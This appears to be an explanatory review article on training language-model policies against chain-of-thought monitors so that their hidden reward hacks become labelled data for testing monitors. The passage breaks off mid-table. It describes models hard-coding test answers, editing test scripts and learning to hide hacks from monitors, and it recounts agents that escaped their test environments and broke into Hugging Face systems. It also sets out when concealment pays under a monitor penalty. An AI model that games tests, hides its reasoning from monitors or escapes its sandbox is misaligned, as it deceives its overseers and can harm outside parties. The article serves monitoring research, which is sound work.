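# Models trained to evade chain-of-thought monitors as labelled data for training and testing those monitors

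## Reasoning monitors and the shortage of labelled hidden intent

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use automated monitors to search that text for signs of misbehaviour. Developers can also use the monitor during training to penalise the model whenever its reasoning reveals misbehaviour. Sometimes the model keeps misbehaving but stops writing about it. The training has then failed to produce a well-behaved model, but it has given researchers data they otherwise lack, namely innocent-looking reasoning from a model whose misbehaviour they can confirm by other means. They could use these texts to test monitors or train better ones. How useful the texts are depends on what they still contain and how closely they resemble the reasoning of a model that hides something for other reasons.

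### Chain of thought and reward hacking

The text that a model writes before its answer or action is its chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Users first obtained such text by prompting chat models to think step by step. Reasoning models learn to produce it through reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task. A grader gives the attempt a numerical score, the reward, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually the grader looks only at the final answer, so the trace can take any form that helps the policy reach a good one. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and institutes, point out that the trace may therefore contain things that training would punish in an answer, such as an intention to misbehave.

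Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a number and returns how many primes lie below it. The policy has access to two tests: for 10 the function should return 4, and for 100 it should return 25. An honest program counts primes, while a dishonest one checks whether the input is 10 or 100 and returns the stored answer. Both pass the two tests and earn the same reward. They can be told apart with a held-out test, which the policy cannot see and the reward does not use, such as checking that the function returns 168 for 1,000.

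The program with the stored answers is an example of reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) defines this as exploiting flaws in a training environment to get high reward without doing what humans intended. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes similar behaviour in real coding agents, which open the file of test cases and write code to return exactly the outputs listed there. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both hacked explicitly on *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes such cheating easy. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between pass rates on visible and held-out tests in longer software projects. Every frontier agent it tested scored near the maximum on the visible tests, and the gap widened by 28 percentage points for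 each tenfold increase in code size.

### What a monitor does and how to score it

A reasoning monitor is a model or classifier that reads a trace and scores it for signs of misbehaviour. Most early ones were prompted monitors, which are general-purpose models given a written instruction about what to look for. A developer can instead fine-tune a monitor by training it further on labelled traces, as Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did with a small language model in *OwlSight*. An activation probe is a small classifier that does a related job using the policy's internal states instead of the text.

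OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors across 24 test environments and found that, in almost every setting, those with access to the reasoning trace did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, so low monitorability can result from a weak monitor or an uninformative trace, which need different remedies.

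Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace might be informative. On hard tasks, a model needs the text as working memory, because a long series of reasoning steps cannot all fit into the computation behind a single word. On easier tasks, the model may still tend to think out loud. In the prime-counting case, a monitor can rely only on this tendency, because storing two answers in a program takes hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also call monitorability fragile. Heavier reinforcement learning could make traces drift away from readable English, and training directly on the content of the trace could make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. New architectures might not use written reasoning at all.

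A monitor usually produces a graded score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Wong and colleagues studied a policy that wrote no reasoning, and their monitors judged its outputs and activations. Their prompted judge gave scores from 0 to 10, and their probe gave scores from 0 to 1. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of the innocent examples in a validation set, a percentage called the false-positive rate. Recall is the share of misbehaving traces that the monitor flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

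A common way to combine them is g-mean², the recall multiplied by the share of innocent traces that the monitor leaves unflagged. With a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the calculation is

0.90 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

A monitor that flags every trace has perfect recall but a g-mean² of zero. A monitor that flags nothing also has a g-mean² of zero. However, its plain accuracy is 98% if 2% of traces contain a hack.

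The score does not account for how rare misbehaviour is. If 100 of 10,000 traces contain a hack, the monitor with a g-mean² of 0.855 catches 90 of them but also flags 495 innocent traces, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that a high false-positive rate does little harm where the developer can easily discard the flagged action and sample another. It does far more harm where each alarm pages an engineer.

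### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI now has monitors that wake engineers. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, agents running on its models escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents were looking for solutions to an evaluation called ExploitGym instead of working them out. This makes the episode a case of reward hacking with real victims. The agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server on 11 July, and OpenAI found the activity on 19 July through its own security alerts.

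No reasoning monitor was running on those evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (late August 2026) states that the monitoring system the company had deployed by then would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT‑5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

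The claim is retrospective, and OpenAI had used hindsight to raise its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour that occurred. An earlier alarm would also have needed somebody to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, including an alert from a cybersecurity tool on 27 June. More importantly here, the technical report describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated grader, so a monitor had plain statements to find. The incident is good evidence that monitoring can work on models that write down what they are doing, but it gives almost no information about how the same monitor would perform on models that do not.

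### Why labels are scarce

Measuring recall on such a policy requires traces of hidden misbehaviour that are labelled as such, but intent is not observable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines this problem for strategic deception, defined as a system's systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To apply that label, a researcher has to know the system's beliefs and goals, and the same behaviour can be consistent with several combinations of them.

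Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarises loan applications for another copy of itself, which then decides on them. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to convey the preference without mentioning it. It might have planned the concealment each time, or it might have picked up a habit of phrasing without any planning. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but they think further experiments would be needed to tell.

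Reward hacking is easier to label than deception because the hack leaves evidence in the code, but labelling it still takes some care. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is not necessarily a hack, since honest programs have bugs too. The opposite error is to overlook a hack that failed. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the attempt separately from the successful exploit. An agent that deletes one failing test and then fails another has still tried to cheat. The choice of label strongly affects what a monitor learns. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits scored a random cheating attempt above a random honest try at the same problem between 13% and 65% of the time, depending on the monitor. Training on attempts raised the range to between 96%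 and 99.8%.

All these labels concern what the policy did. Its intent is harder to label, because a labeller who relies on the trace misses any plan the policy didn't write there. Suppose a policy hacks 100 times and the plan appears in 60 of the traces. The labeller marks those 60 as hacks and the other 40 as benign. Measured against these labels, a monitor that flags 57 of the 60 and none of the 40 has a recall of 0.95, but its real recall is 0.57. A more careful labeller would get the same result, because the other 40 traces don't show the plan. Smith and colleagues point out that labels from the chain of thought count all unverbalised deception as benign, so they cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of verbalised deception.

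They still consider such labels sound for the models of late 2025, which could do little complex deception without writing it down. That argument does not cover simple hacks. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained policies on a true reward and on a flawed one. In their coding task, the true reward required a program to pass every test case, while the flawed reward required it to pass some and fail others. An output counted as a hack if it scored higher on the flawed reward than on the true one, so labelling it did not require reading the reasoning. Across three tasks and three models, a prompted monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. A labeller relying on the reasoning traces would have missed most of the hacks, since the traces mainly discussed the task as stated.

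### Four sources of labels

Researchers who want examples of misbehaviour for a reasoning monitor can get the labels in four ways, and each has a cost.

- They can read the trace and label it by what it contains. This works well when the policy states its plan, and it fails on every case where the plan is missing from the text.
- They can prompt a model to misbehave, so that the prompt supplies the label. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a model playing a deceptive character has any deceptive intent, and Yan and Hewitt observe that a trace often repeats the cue that induced the hack, which makes the monitor's job too easy.
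- They can implant an objective by fine-tuning and so create a model organism, a model with a deliberate flaw for study. The researcher knows what the training aimed at, but Smith and colleagues caution that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions more than its beliefs and may leave it with only a reflex.
- They can train a policy under a monitor's penalty, so that it earns reward for the task and loses reward when its reasoning reveals a hack. If held-out tests or other checks on the output show that the hacking goes on, they supply a label that does not depend on the trace.

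The last method rests on a 2025 finding by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Later papers, including *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, report that the team found training against a reasoning monitor can leave a policy's bad behaviour in place while making it harder to detect in the chain of thought. In this outcome, called obfuscated reward hacking, the policy keeps exploiting the grader but its trace no longer reveals the exploit. Evasion-trained traces are traces from a policy that was trained against a monitor in this way or fine-tuned to evade one.

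For some time, only a company with its own closed training systems had demonstrated the effect. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* has since reproduced it on open models, including on a set of basic programming problems that the policy could have solved honestly, so outside researchers can now produce evasion-trained traces. Korbak and colleagues had already named one use for a policy trained to evade monitors in 2025, when they listed adversarially training a monitor against an agent that tries to hide its misbehaviour as one way to build better monitors.

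## How training against a monitor yields traces with a known label

When developers train a policy against a reasoning monitor, they combine two scores. One depends only on the output *o*, such as the program the policy submits, and the other depends only on the trace *z*:

R(z, o) = T(o) − λ · M(z)

T(o) is the task score, M(z) is the monitor's suspicion score for the trace, and λ sets the size of the penalty for suspicion. The formula does not compare the trace with the output. A policy can therefore describe one program in its trace and submit another without losing any reward, as long as the submitted program passes the visible tests and the monitor does not score the trace as suspicious.

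### Why hiding a hack can pay

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained several policies with a reward of this form. In their coding task, a program earned 1 point if it passed the visible tests and 0 if it failed. The monitor added 1 point if it found no hack in the trace and subtracted 1 point if it found one. This matches the formula with λ = 2, apart from a constant that every attempt receives. An honest program that passed the tests therefore earned 2 points if the monitor cleared its trace. A hack that passed them earned the same if the monitor missed it and 0 points if the monitor flagged it.

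Training turns this tie into a habit of hiding in a few steps:

1. The policy makes 16 attempts at the same problem. Some of them are hacks, and their traces differ in how much they reveal.
2. The hacks that the monitor misses earn 2 points more than the hacks it flags, even if the programs are identical.
3. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, the update reinforces the innocent-looking trace and the hack together.
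4. In the next round, the policy writes such traces more often from the start, and the comparison repeats.

The policy could also avoid the penalty by giving up the hack. Which change pays better depends on how often honest work succeeds. Suppose that honest programs pass the visible tests with probability p and hacks pass with probability h, and that the monitor flags honest traces at rate a and hack traces at rate b. On average, hacking earns more if

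h − p > λ(b − a).

The policy in the coding task was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Before any reinforcement learning, it solved about 69% of the training problems on the first attempt. If a hack always passes, the left side is 0.31. With λ = 2, hacking earns more reward if the monitor flags hack traces less than about 15 percentage points more often than honest ones. On the mathematics questions in the same paper, the model solved only about 7%, so the threshold would be about 46 points with the same reward weights. Raising λ helps only while the monitor flags hack traces more often than honest ones, because the right side is zero for any λ once it flags both at the same rate.

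Anwar and colleagues also tried a different incentive, adding 1 point to a trace's reward when the monitor's verdict matched the true label and subtracting 1 point when it did not. An honest success then earned 3 points, and every hack earned 1 point, whether hidden or open. By the end of training, the policy hacked in 5.5% of attempts with this incentive and 72.0% without it.

That method needs a true label for every training attempt, and it may not work generally. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that directly rewarding a monitor's accuracy produced only limited and inconsistent gains in monitorability. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no signal gives the policy little guidance on how to change its trace.

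### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before any training, whether a pair of rewards will make traces less informative. They assume a model's trace starts out describing the important steps of its reasoning. A reward on the trace then changes what the model writes, while a reward on the output changes the computation it has to carry out. The prediction depends on whether a high-scoring trace can still describe that computation.

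- Two rewards are aligned if writing a high-scoring trace forces the model to do computations that also improve its output. A reward for sound steps in a derivation is an example.
- They are orthogonal if some trace both scores well and accurately describes the computation needed for a good output. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal to the task score, because a model can announce a hack in capitals.
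- They are in conflict if no high-scoring trace can describe the necessary computation. A penalty for mentioning a hack conflicts with a task score that the model can earn only by hacking.

The researchers tested these predictions in two environments. In one, the model inserted a backdoor into code and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model tracked a series of coin flips to find the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. A length penalty counted as an in-conflict reward in the coin environment because it led the model to use abbreviations that left readers unsure what the model was reasoning about. Monitorability fell sharply under in-conflict rewards and stayed high under aligned and orthogonal ones.

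In-conflict rewards were also consistently the hardest to optimise. The researchers attribute this to the models' strong default tendency to reason openly, which only heavy training pressure can overcome. If they are right, traces in some earlier experiments may have stayed readable because the pressure was too weak, and a developer who wants evasion-trained traces cannot assume that adding a penalty will produce them.

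Evading a monitor is also harder when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. Anwar and colleagues trained a policy with 3 billion parameters on simple equations, rewarding it when it solved the equation but the monitor predicted from the trace that it would fail. The monitor came to predict failure for almost every trace, but the policy's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60% because it left out steps that it could not always do without writing them down. A policy with 7 billion parameters fooled the monitor almost completely without the same loss of accuracy. A hack as simple as storing two answers should be even easier to carry out without writing out the steps.

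### Four possible results of training

Training against a monitor can end in four ways.

| Result | What the policy does | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | Solves the task as intended | The actual approach |
| Open hacking | Exploits the grader | Signs of the exploit |
| Hidden hacking | Exploits the grader | Apparently ordinary work |
| Collapse | Stops giving usable answers, or becomes unstable in training | Little of use |

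Only hidden hacking yields the data that researchers lack. Honest work contains no misbehaviour to detect, and existing monitors can find open hacks. A collapsed policy writes text that a working model probably wouldn't, so a monitor trained on it could learn to recognise the collapse instead of the hack.

*The Obfuscation Atlas* lists similar outcomes for training against deception detectors that read a model's internal states. The model either stays honest or becomes deceptive, and it can evade the detector in two ways. Hard-coded answers could arise naturally in the paper's coding environment, whereas earlier studies of such evasion directly rewarded models for harmful output.

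### Detection with and without a monitor penalty

Anwar and colleagues compared training with and without a monitor penalty on three tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on coding and mathematics, and a version of it specialised in code on the third task. The monitor, another copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the problem and the trace but not the output.

The coding task used MBPP, a set of 974 short Python exercises with three tests each. The researchers showed the policy two of the tests, based its reward only on those, and held out the third. Before reinforcement learning, they lightly fine-tuned the policy on programs that hacked the visible tests, so that it would try hacks as well as honest solutions.

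The mathematics task used questions that another model had nearly always failed. Its grader had a planted flaw that made it accept any negative number as well as the correct answer, and the policy's instructions included a hint about this. In the third task, the policy translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Any translation that compiled earned the reward, even a trivial statement unrelated to the original. A separate model judged whether the translation was faithful.

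| Task | Monitor penalty | Hacking rate | Monitor accuracy | Possible range of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 95.7% | 92.5% | 92–97% |
| Coding | Yes | 72.0% | 28.5% | 1–40% |
| Mathematics | No | 99.1% | 31.9% | 31–32% |
| Mathematics | Yes | 96.9% | 6.4% | 3–7% |
| Lean | No | 85.1% | 16.0% | 1–19% |
| Lean | Yes | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0–1% |

The ranges for recall follow from the other two figures. On the coding task with the penalty, 28.0% of attempts were not hacks. Recall was about 1% if the monitor correctly cleared all of these, since they would then account for almost all of its 28.5% accuracy, and 40% if it wrongly flagged them all. Recall was probably near the low end, because the policy had been trained specifically to avoid flags.

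On the coding task, the penalty turned mostly detectable hacking into mostly hidden hacking, but the change may be less dramatic than it looks. The monitor was instructed to treat too little explanation as a sign of hacking, so it could flag a trace that never described a hack. A separate model rated how fully the final traces explained the answers, and the traces from training without the penalty scored only 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of the hacking counted as open may therefore have involved very little reasoning.

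In mathematics and Lean, the monitor missed most hacks even without the penalty. The traces read like genuine attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but the policy then gave an output that exploited the grader. Adding the penalty reduced detection further. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the Lean experiment with Gemma-4-12B-IT, a model from another family. The monitor's accuracy ended at 17.1% without the penalty and 1.9% with it, while the policy hacked in 83.2% and 97.6% of attempts, respectively.

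The same reward did not always lead to the same result. In the coding runs with the penalty, the policy hacked less during roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned to hacking once it had learned to evade the monitor. A developer who stopped training early might have concluded that the penalty worked. On the mathematics task, the researchers also tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the monitor and told it about the flaw in the grader. Of three runs that differed only in their random seed, two ended in mostly honest work and the third ended with hidden hacks in nearly every attempt. When the researchers instead trained a policy with 3 billion parameters against the original monitor, training became unstable after about 800 steps.

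These results also complicate the prediction from in-conflict rewards. When the researchers based the reward on all three coding tests, the policy solved 78.3% of the problems. Honest solutions could therefore have earned both the task score and the monitor's approval on most problems, so by a strict reading of the definition, the two rewards conflicted only on the rest. Yet the policy trained against the monitor hacked in 72.0% of attempts. Its starting point probably matters, since it had already learned to hack and a hidden hack earned as much as an honest solution. Whether a policy hides its hacks depends on what it already tends to do as well as on what the reward permits.

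### Fine-tuning on hacks that a monitor missed

A policy can also learn to write such traces by imitation. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on its own hacks that a monitor had failed to flag. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and deliberately gave the model incorrect visible tests. A program that passed these tests counted as a hack because passing them required contradicting the problem description.

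The researchers sampled about 5,000 attempts without encouraging the model to hack. Just over 400 of these were hacks that the monitor did not flag. A stronger monitor then rated how well each of these traces concealed the model's awareness that the tests were faulty. It found that 76 of them clearly stated that awareness, so a trace that one monitor misses does not necessarily conceal the hack. The researchers made one training set from the 130 best-concealed traces and a larger one from the 233 that met a looser standard.

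| Model | Hacking rate | Share of hacks the first monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.7% | 49.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the 130 best-concealed traces | 5.4% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the larger set of 233 | 3.4% | 56.5% |

Fine-tuning on the smaller set made hacks harder to catch, while the larger set made them easier to catch. The researchers suggest that the additional traces revealed more and contained hacks that were less blatant. The difference in detection could also easily be partly noise, because the numbers are small. The evaluation covered 164 problems under four sampling configurations, so with one attempt per combination, the first two rows would rest on about 31 and 35 hacks.

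The researchers ran the experiment mainly to test a countermeasure in which they openly ask for the unwanted behaviour in the fine-tuning instructions, then remove those instructions after training. With the smaller training set, this raised the share of hacks caught to between 40.2% and 59.3%, depending on the instruction.

This route produced far fewer hacks and much weaker hiding than reinforcement learning on the coding task. The model also learned by copying examples that had escaped a monitor, without ever losing reward for being caught. A dataset that mixes both routes should include the source of each trace.

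### One hiding checkpoint in numbers

*Monitorability Is Trainable* contains a much stronger example of hidden hacking. The researchers repeated the MBPP set-up with three policies and kept the one that hacked most often at the end of training. They wanted a damaged policy to repair, but the checkpoint also shows what a batch of evasion-trained traces looks like. It is not typical of such training, because they selected it for frequent hacking.

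They ran the checkpoint four times on each of 192 problems it had not trained on, giving 768 attempts. The monitor read only the traces.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 9 | 654 | 663 |
| Not a hack | 3 | 102 | 105 |
| Total | 12 | 756 | 768 |

Of the 768 traces, 663 (86.3%) contain hacks. The monitor flags 9 of those 663 (a recall of 1.4%) and 3 of the 105 traces without hacks (a false-positive rate of 2.9%). A flag therefore lowers the probability that a trace contains a hack from about 86% to 75% (9/12).

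A flagged attempt is less likely than average to be a hack, because the monitor flags hacks less often than it flags other attempts. A flag multiplies the odds of a hack by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, which is about 0.48 here. The odds therefore fall from 663 to 105, or about 6.3 to 1, to 3 to 1. The same ratio would lower the odds at any initial hacking rate.

The monitor's verdicts seem to have carried almost no information about this policy, with a g-mean² of about 0.013. Its flags are not good evidence of innocence either, because there were only 12. If they had fallen on attempts at random, nine or fewer would have been hacks about one time in five.

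For someone collecting data, the valuable part of the table is the 654 hacks that the monitor did not flag, which make up 85% of all the attempts. A researcher could give these traces to a new monitor and measure its recall on hacks that the old one missed.

The 105 other attempts are less clear-cut. Of these, 86 (11.2% of all 768 attempts) passed all three tests, and 19 failed at least one visible test. The paper counts those 19 as non-hacks, though some may have been failed attempts to cheat. With only 105 non-hacks, a few wrong labels would noticeably change the false-positive rate.

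### Incentive, behaviour and intent

A label on a trace from a policy trained to evade a monitor can describe the policy's incentive, behaviour or intent. The incentive is what training rewarded or penalised. It is the same for every trace from a run, and researchers know it because they wrote the reward. Behaviour is what the policy did on a particular attempt, and held-out tests give evidence of it. Intent is whether the policy meant to cheat and to conceal the cheating on that attempt. Researchers can only infer intent, even when they know the incentive and the behaviour.

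An honest but incomplete solution, such as a real prime-counting algorithm that handles 10 and 100 but is too slow for 1,000, gets the same test results as the program with two stored answers. *Countdown-Code* warns about confusing the two. *EvilGenie* shows that such cases are common enough to matter. Human reviewers examined 14 programs that had passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks. Four were honest, but three of these were too slow and one missed an edge case. The other three used heuristics, which are shortcuts that work for many inputs without solving the general problem.

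The honest programs in *EvilGenie* each failed only one held-out test, so the number of failures helped distinguish them from hacks. That doesn't work for the MBPP task, which has only one held-out test. The policy that Anwar and colleagues trained on all three tests gives a rough estimate of the labelling error. It had no reason to fit only two of them, but 7.0% of its attempts passed those two and failed the third. If honest bugs were equally common in the hiding checkpoint, about 54 of its 663 hacks would be mislabelled. The real number may well be lower, because a policy that hacks most of the time makes fewer honest attempts.

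The reverse error occurs when a hard-coded program passes every test. A prime counter that stores the answers for 10, 100 and 1,000 would pass, and a policy might have learned the answer for 1,000 if the exercise had appeared in its earlier training data. Held-out tests would then label the program correct. If a monitor flagged the trace, the evaluation would count a justified alarm as a false positive.

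*EvilGenie* used up to ten held-out tests per problem. On problems with clear specifications, no outright hard-coded solution passed all of them. Three heuristic programs by Claude Code did pass, because the tests covered the possible inputs poorly. In another case, Google's Gemini edited the test script before its last test run and then submitted a correct solution. The researchers classified this as reward hacking, although no test of the final program could have revealed it.

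Reading the code can correct some of these errors while keeping the label independent of the trace. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 judged programs from the problem and the code. It made one false accusation on the problems with clear specifications and missed no hack that the researchers knew of. But the data contained only 12 hacks, and short programming exercises are easier to judge than larger projects. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, but their verdict matched the human label in only 18. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that a difficult label is right. This also matters for the Lean results, because a model supplied the true labels there.

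The hiding checkpoint also wrote 86 fully correct programs, under the same incentive as its 663 hacks. Labelling every trace from this checkpoint as hidden misbehaviour would mislabel these 86. A label based on behaviour counts them as innocent examples, which are particularly useful because they share the checkpoint's writing habits. A monitor that flags them along with the hacks has probably learned to recognise the checkpoint rather than the cheating. It is unknown whether the checkpoint tried to solve these problems properly or wrote its usual trace and happened to produce correct code.

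Comparing training runs with and without the penalty gives better evidence about why traces don't reveal a hack than inspecting individual traces. On the coding task, the monitor missed between 3% and 8% of hacks without the penalty and at least 60% with it, so the penalty probably caused most of the misses in the runs that used it. In mathematics, the monitor missed about 68% without the penalty and at least 93% with it. The model had an incentive to hide its hacks in both tasks, but in mathematics the monitor would probably have missed roughly seven in ten of those undetected hacks even without the penalty.

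Even on the coding task, this explains how training changed the policy but does not show that the policy planned to deceive anyone. The policy's instructions asked it to reason step by step and did not mention a monitor, so it could have planned to deceive one only if it had worked out that a monitor existed. A habit of phrasing would produce the same results, as with the loan summaries that Smith and colleagues describe.

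## Three views of what the traces are worth

The hiding checkpoint left researchers with 654 hacks that a monitor had missed. There are three main views of how such a collection is useful. The hard-test view is that it gives reasoning monitors the difficult test they have lacked. The blind-spot view is that it mostly records the weaknesses of the one monitor that the policy trained against. The other-uses view is that the labels are valuable but researchers should not use them for reading the traces. Researchers seldom argue for any of these views outright. Most of the support comes from their choice of methods and their results, and some papers support more than one view.

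### The hard-test view

The first argument for using the traces to test monitors is that their labels do not depend on what the policy wrote in its reasoning. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained six policies on short programming exercises, with a penalty from a monitor that estimated how early in its reasoning a policy had settled on its answer. At the end of training, the median penalty score was zero in all six runs. In held-out tests, however, three of the policies hacked in 9% to 16% of attempts and the other three in 88% to 94%, a difference that could not be detected from the median score alone.

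The main objection is that these labels record behaviour, while the monitors people most want to test are supposed to catch hidden intent. Smith and colleagues expect that the model in their loan example concealed its preference out of habit. They warn that such reflexive deception may have little in common with strategic deception inside a model, so a detector that is excellent at finding one could fail on the other.

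However, many uses of a monitor only require it to predict behaviour. A developer who wants to stop a coding agent from faking its test results can act on an alarm without knowing whether the agent planned to fake them. Smith and colleagues consider such concrete misbehaviour a useful target for detectors and harder to fake, though different from strategic deception. The objection therefore limits what a good score means. Such a score would be evidence that a monitor can catch hidden reward hacking, but not that it can catch a model with a long-term plan to deceive its developers.

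The hard-test view also relies on the claim that monitors look better than they are when models openly state their intent. Smith and colleagues say that a detector developed on such examples would need to be tested on cases where the model does not state its intent.

Researchers who build model organisms come closest to this view. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) note that earlier model organisms had only modest control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which limited how hard they could test a monitor. The team built one with more control and offers it as a testbed for monitoring failures and possible remedies.

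Their model organism also supports an objection, because it was never trained to evade monitors yet revealed less than the original model. Yan and Hewitt likewise obtained mostly undetected hacks by applying a flawed reward to the output alone. If researchers can get silent misbehaviour in these ways, they may not need evasion-trained traces. The best reply is that a monitor penalty specifically rewards the policy for removing whatever the monitor was relying on. In the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, the penalty reduced detection even on tasks where the monitor already missed most hacks. A test set could include both kinds of trace to reveal whether a monitor handles only one.

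### Does real training exert similar pressure?

A hard test is more useful if it resembles something that happens outside the laboratory, and supporters of the hard-test view can cite several accidents. OpenAI has a policy against grading models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, but its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company did so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. A new automated system for detecting such errors found them.

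Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed far fewer of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training.

The obvious objection is that this pressure was weak and undirected. The graders could see the reasoning, but nobody had asked them to punish a model for revealing a hack. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Seeing the reasoning also had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave.

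Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined this evidence in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought that its investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. But the review also describes a way in which serious damage could have escaped notice:

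1. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that in 0.1% of those, the model wrote that it wanted power for itself.
2. Suppose that the grader gave lower rewards in those cases and was unaffected by the reasoning everywhere else.
3. The model could then learn to stop mentioning such goals, while its reasoning on every other subject stayed the same.
4. General tests of monitorability would not change, because they do not measure whether a model mentions this particular goal.

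In this scenario, the pressure falls on only about 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) But the reviewer thinks OpenAI's reinforcement learning could be so extensive that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the amount in almost all the published research on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI also ran its own experiments, all but one of which put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than the accidents had. The reviewer found these convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but expects training to change some properties of a trace faster than others. The reviewer tentatively gives a 3% chance that the accidental grading taught the models to suppress signs of misaligned goals or something similarly concerning.

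Korbak and colleagues note that training can affect the trace even when the reward does not depend on it directly. For example, a model that learns to write acceptable outputs may begin to write its reasoning in the same way. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this spillover matters more than the accidental grading of reasoning did.

These incidents make it reasonable to prepare for real models to be somewhat less candid, but they don't show that any released model hides its hacks as thoroughly as a policy that lost reward whenever a monitor caught it. If spillover is the larger problem, traces from policies rewarded only for their outputs might also be a more realistic test.

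### The blind-spot view

The penalty in evasion training depends only on one monitor's score, so training favours traces that this monitor misjudges, for whatever reason. Another monitor that does not make the same mistake may classify these traces easily, and its good result would be weak evidence that it can catch hidden hacks in general.

Wong and colleagues' findings support the blind-spot view, though they do not discuss evasion-trained traces as a source of data. They found that policies learned evasive behaviour aimed at the monitor in use, and that simulated monitors with random errors often worked better than real ones of similar accuracy, because random errors leave no pattern to exploit. They advise developers to check that monitors are robust and that the monitors' errors are not correlated.

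One objection is that a policy can fool a monitor by leaving the hack out of its reasoning. No reader could find the missing statement, so the omission hardly seems to be a blind spot of one monitor. But a trace that omits the hack still has to get past the target monitor. Anwar and colleagues had prompted their monitor to distrust thin explanations, and when they added the monitor penalty, ratings of how fully the traces explained the answers rose from 0.8 to 1.7 out of 4 on the coding task and from 2.1 to 3.3 on the mathematics task. Some of the increase in coding may come from honest attempts, which were more common with the penalty. In mathematics, nearly all the attempts were hacks with and without the penalty, so the policy had probably learned to write the fuller reasoning that this monitor accepted. The rating hardly changed on the Lean task.

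#### How selection affects a second monitor's score

Testing a new monitor on hacks that an old one missed has a further problem. Suppose a policy has written 1,000 hacks and monitors A and B each miss 100 of them, so both have a recall of 90%. A researcher then collects the 100 hacks that A missed and gives them to B.

If the two monitors' misses are independent, B misses about 10% of this set, as it would of any other set of hacks, and catches about 90 of the 100. If the monitors share 60 misses, B catches only 40.

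| | Independent misses | 60 shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| B's recall on all 1,000 hacks | 90% | 90% |
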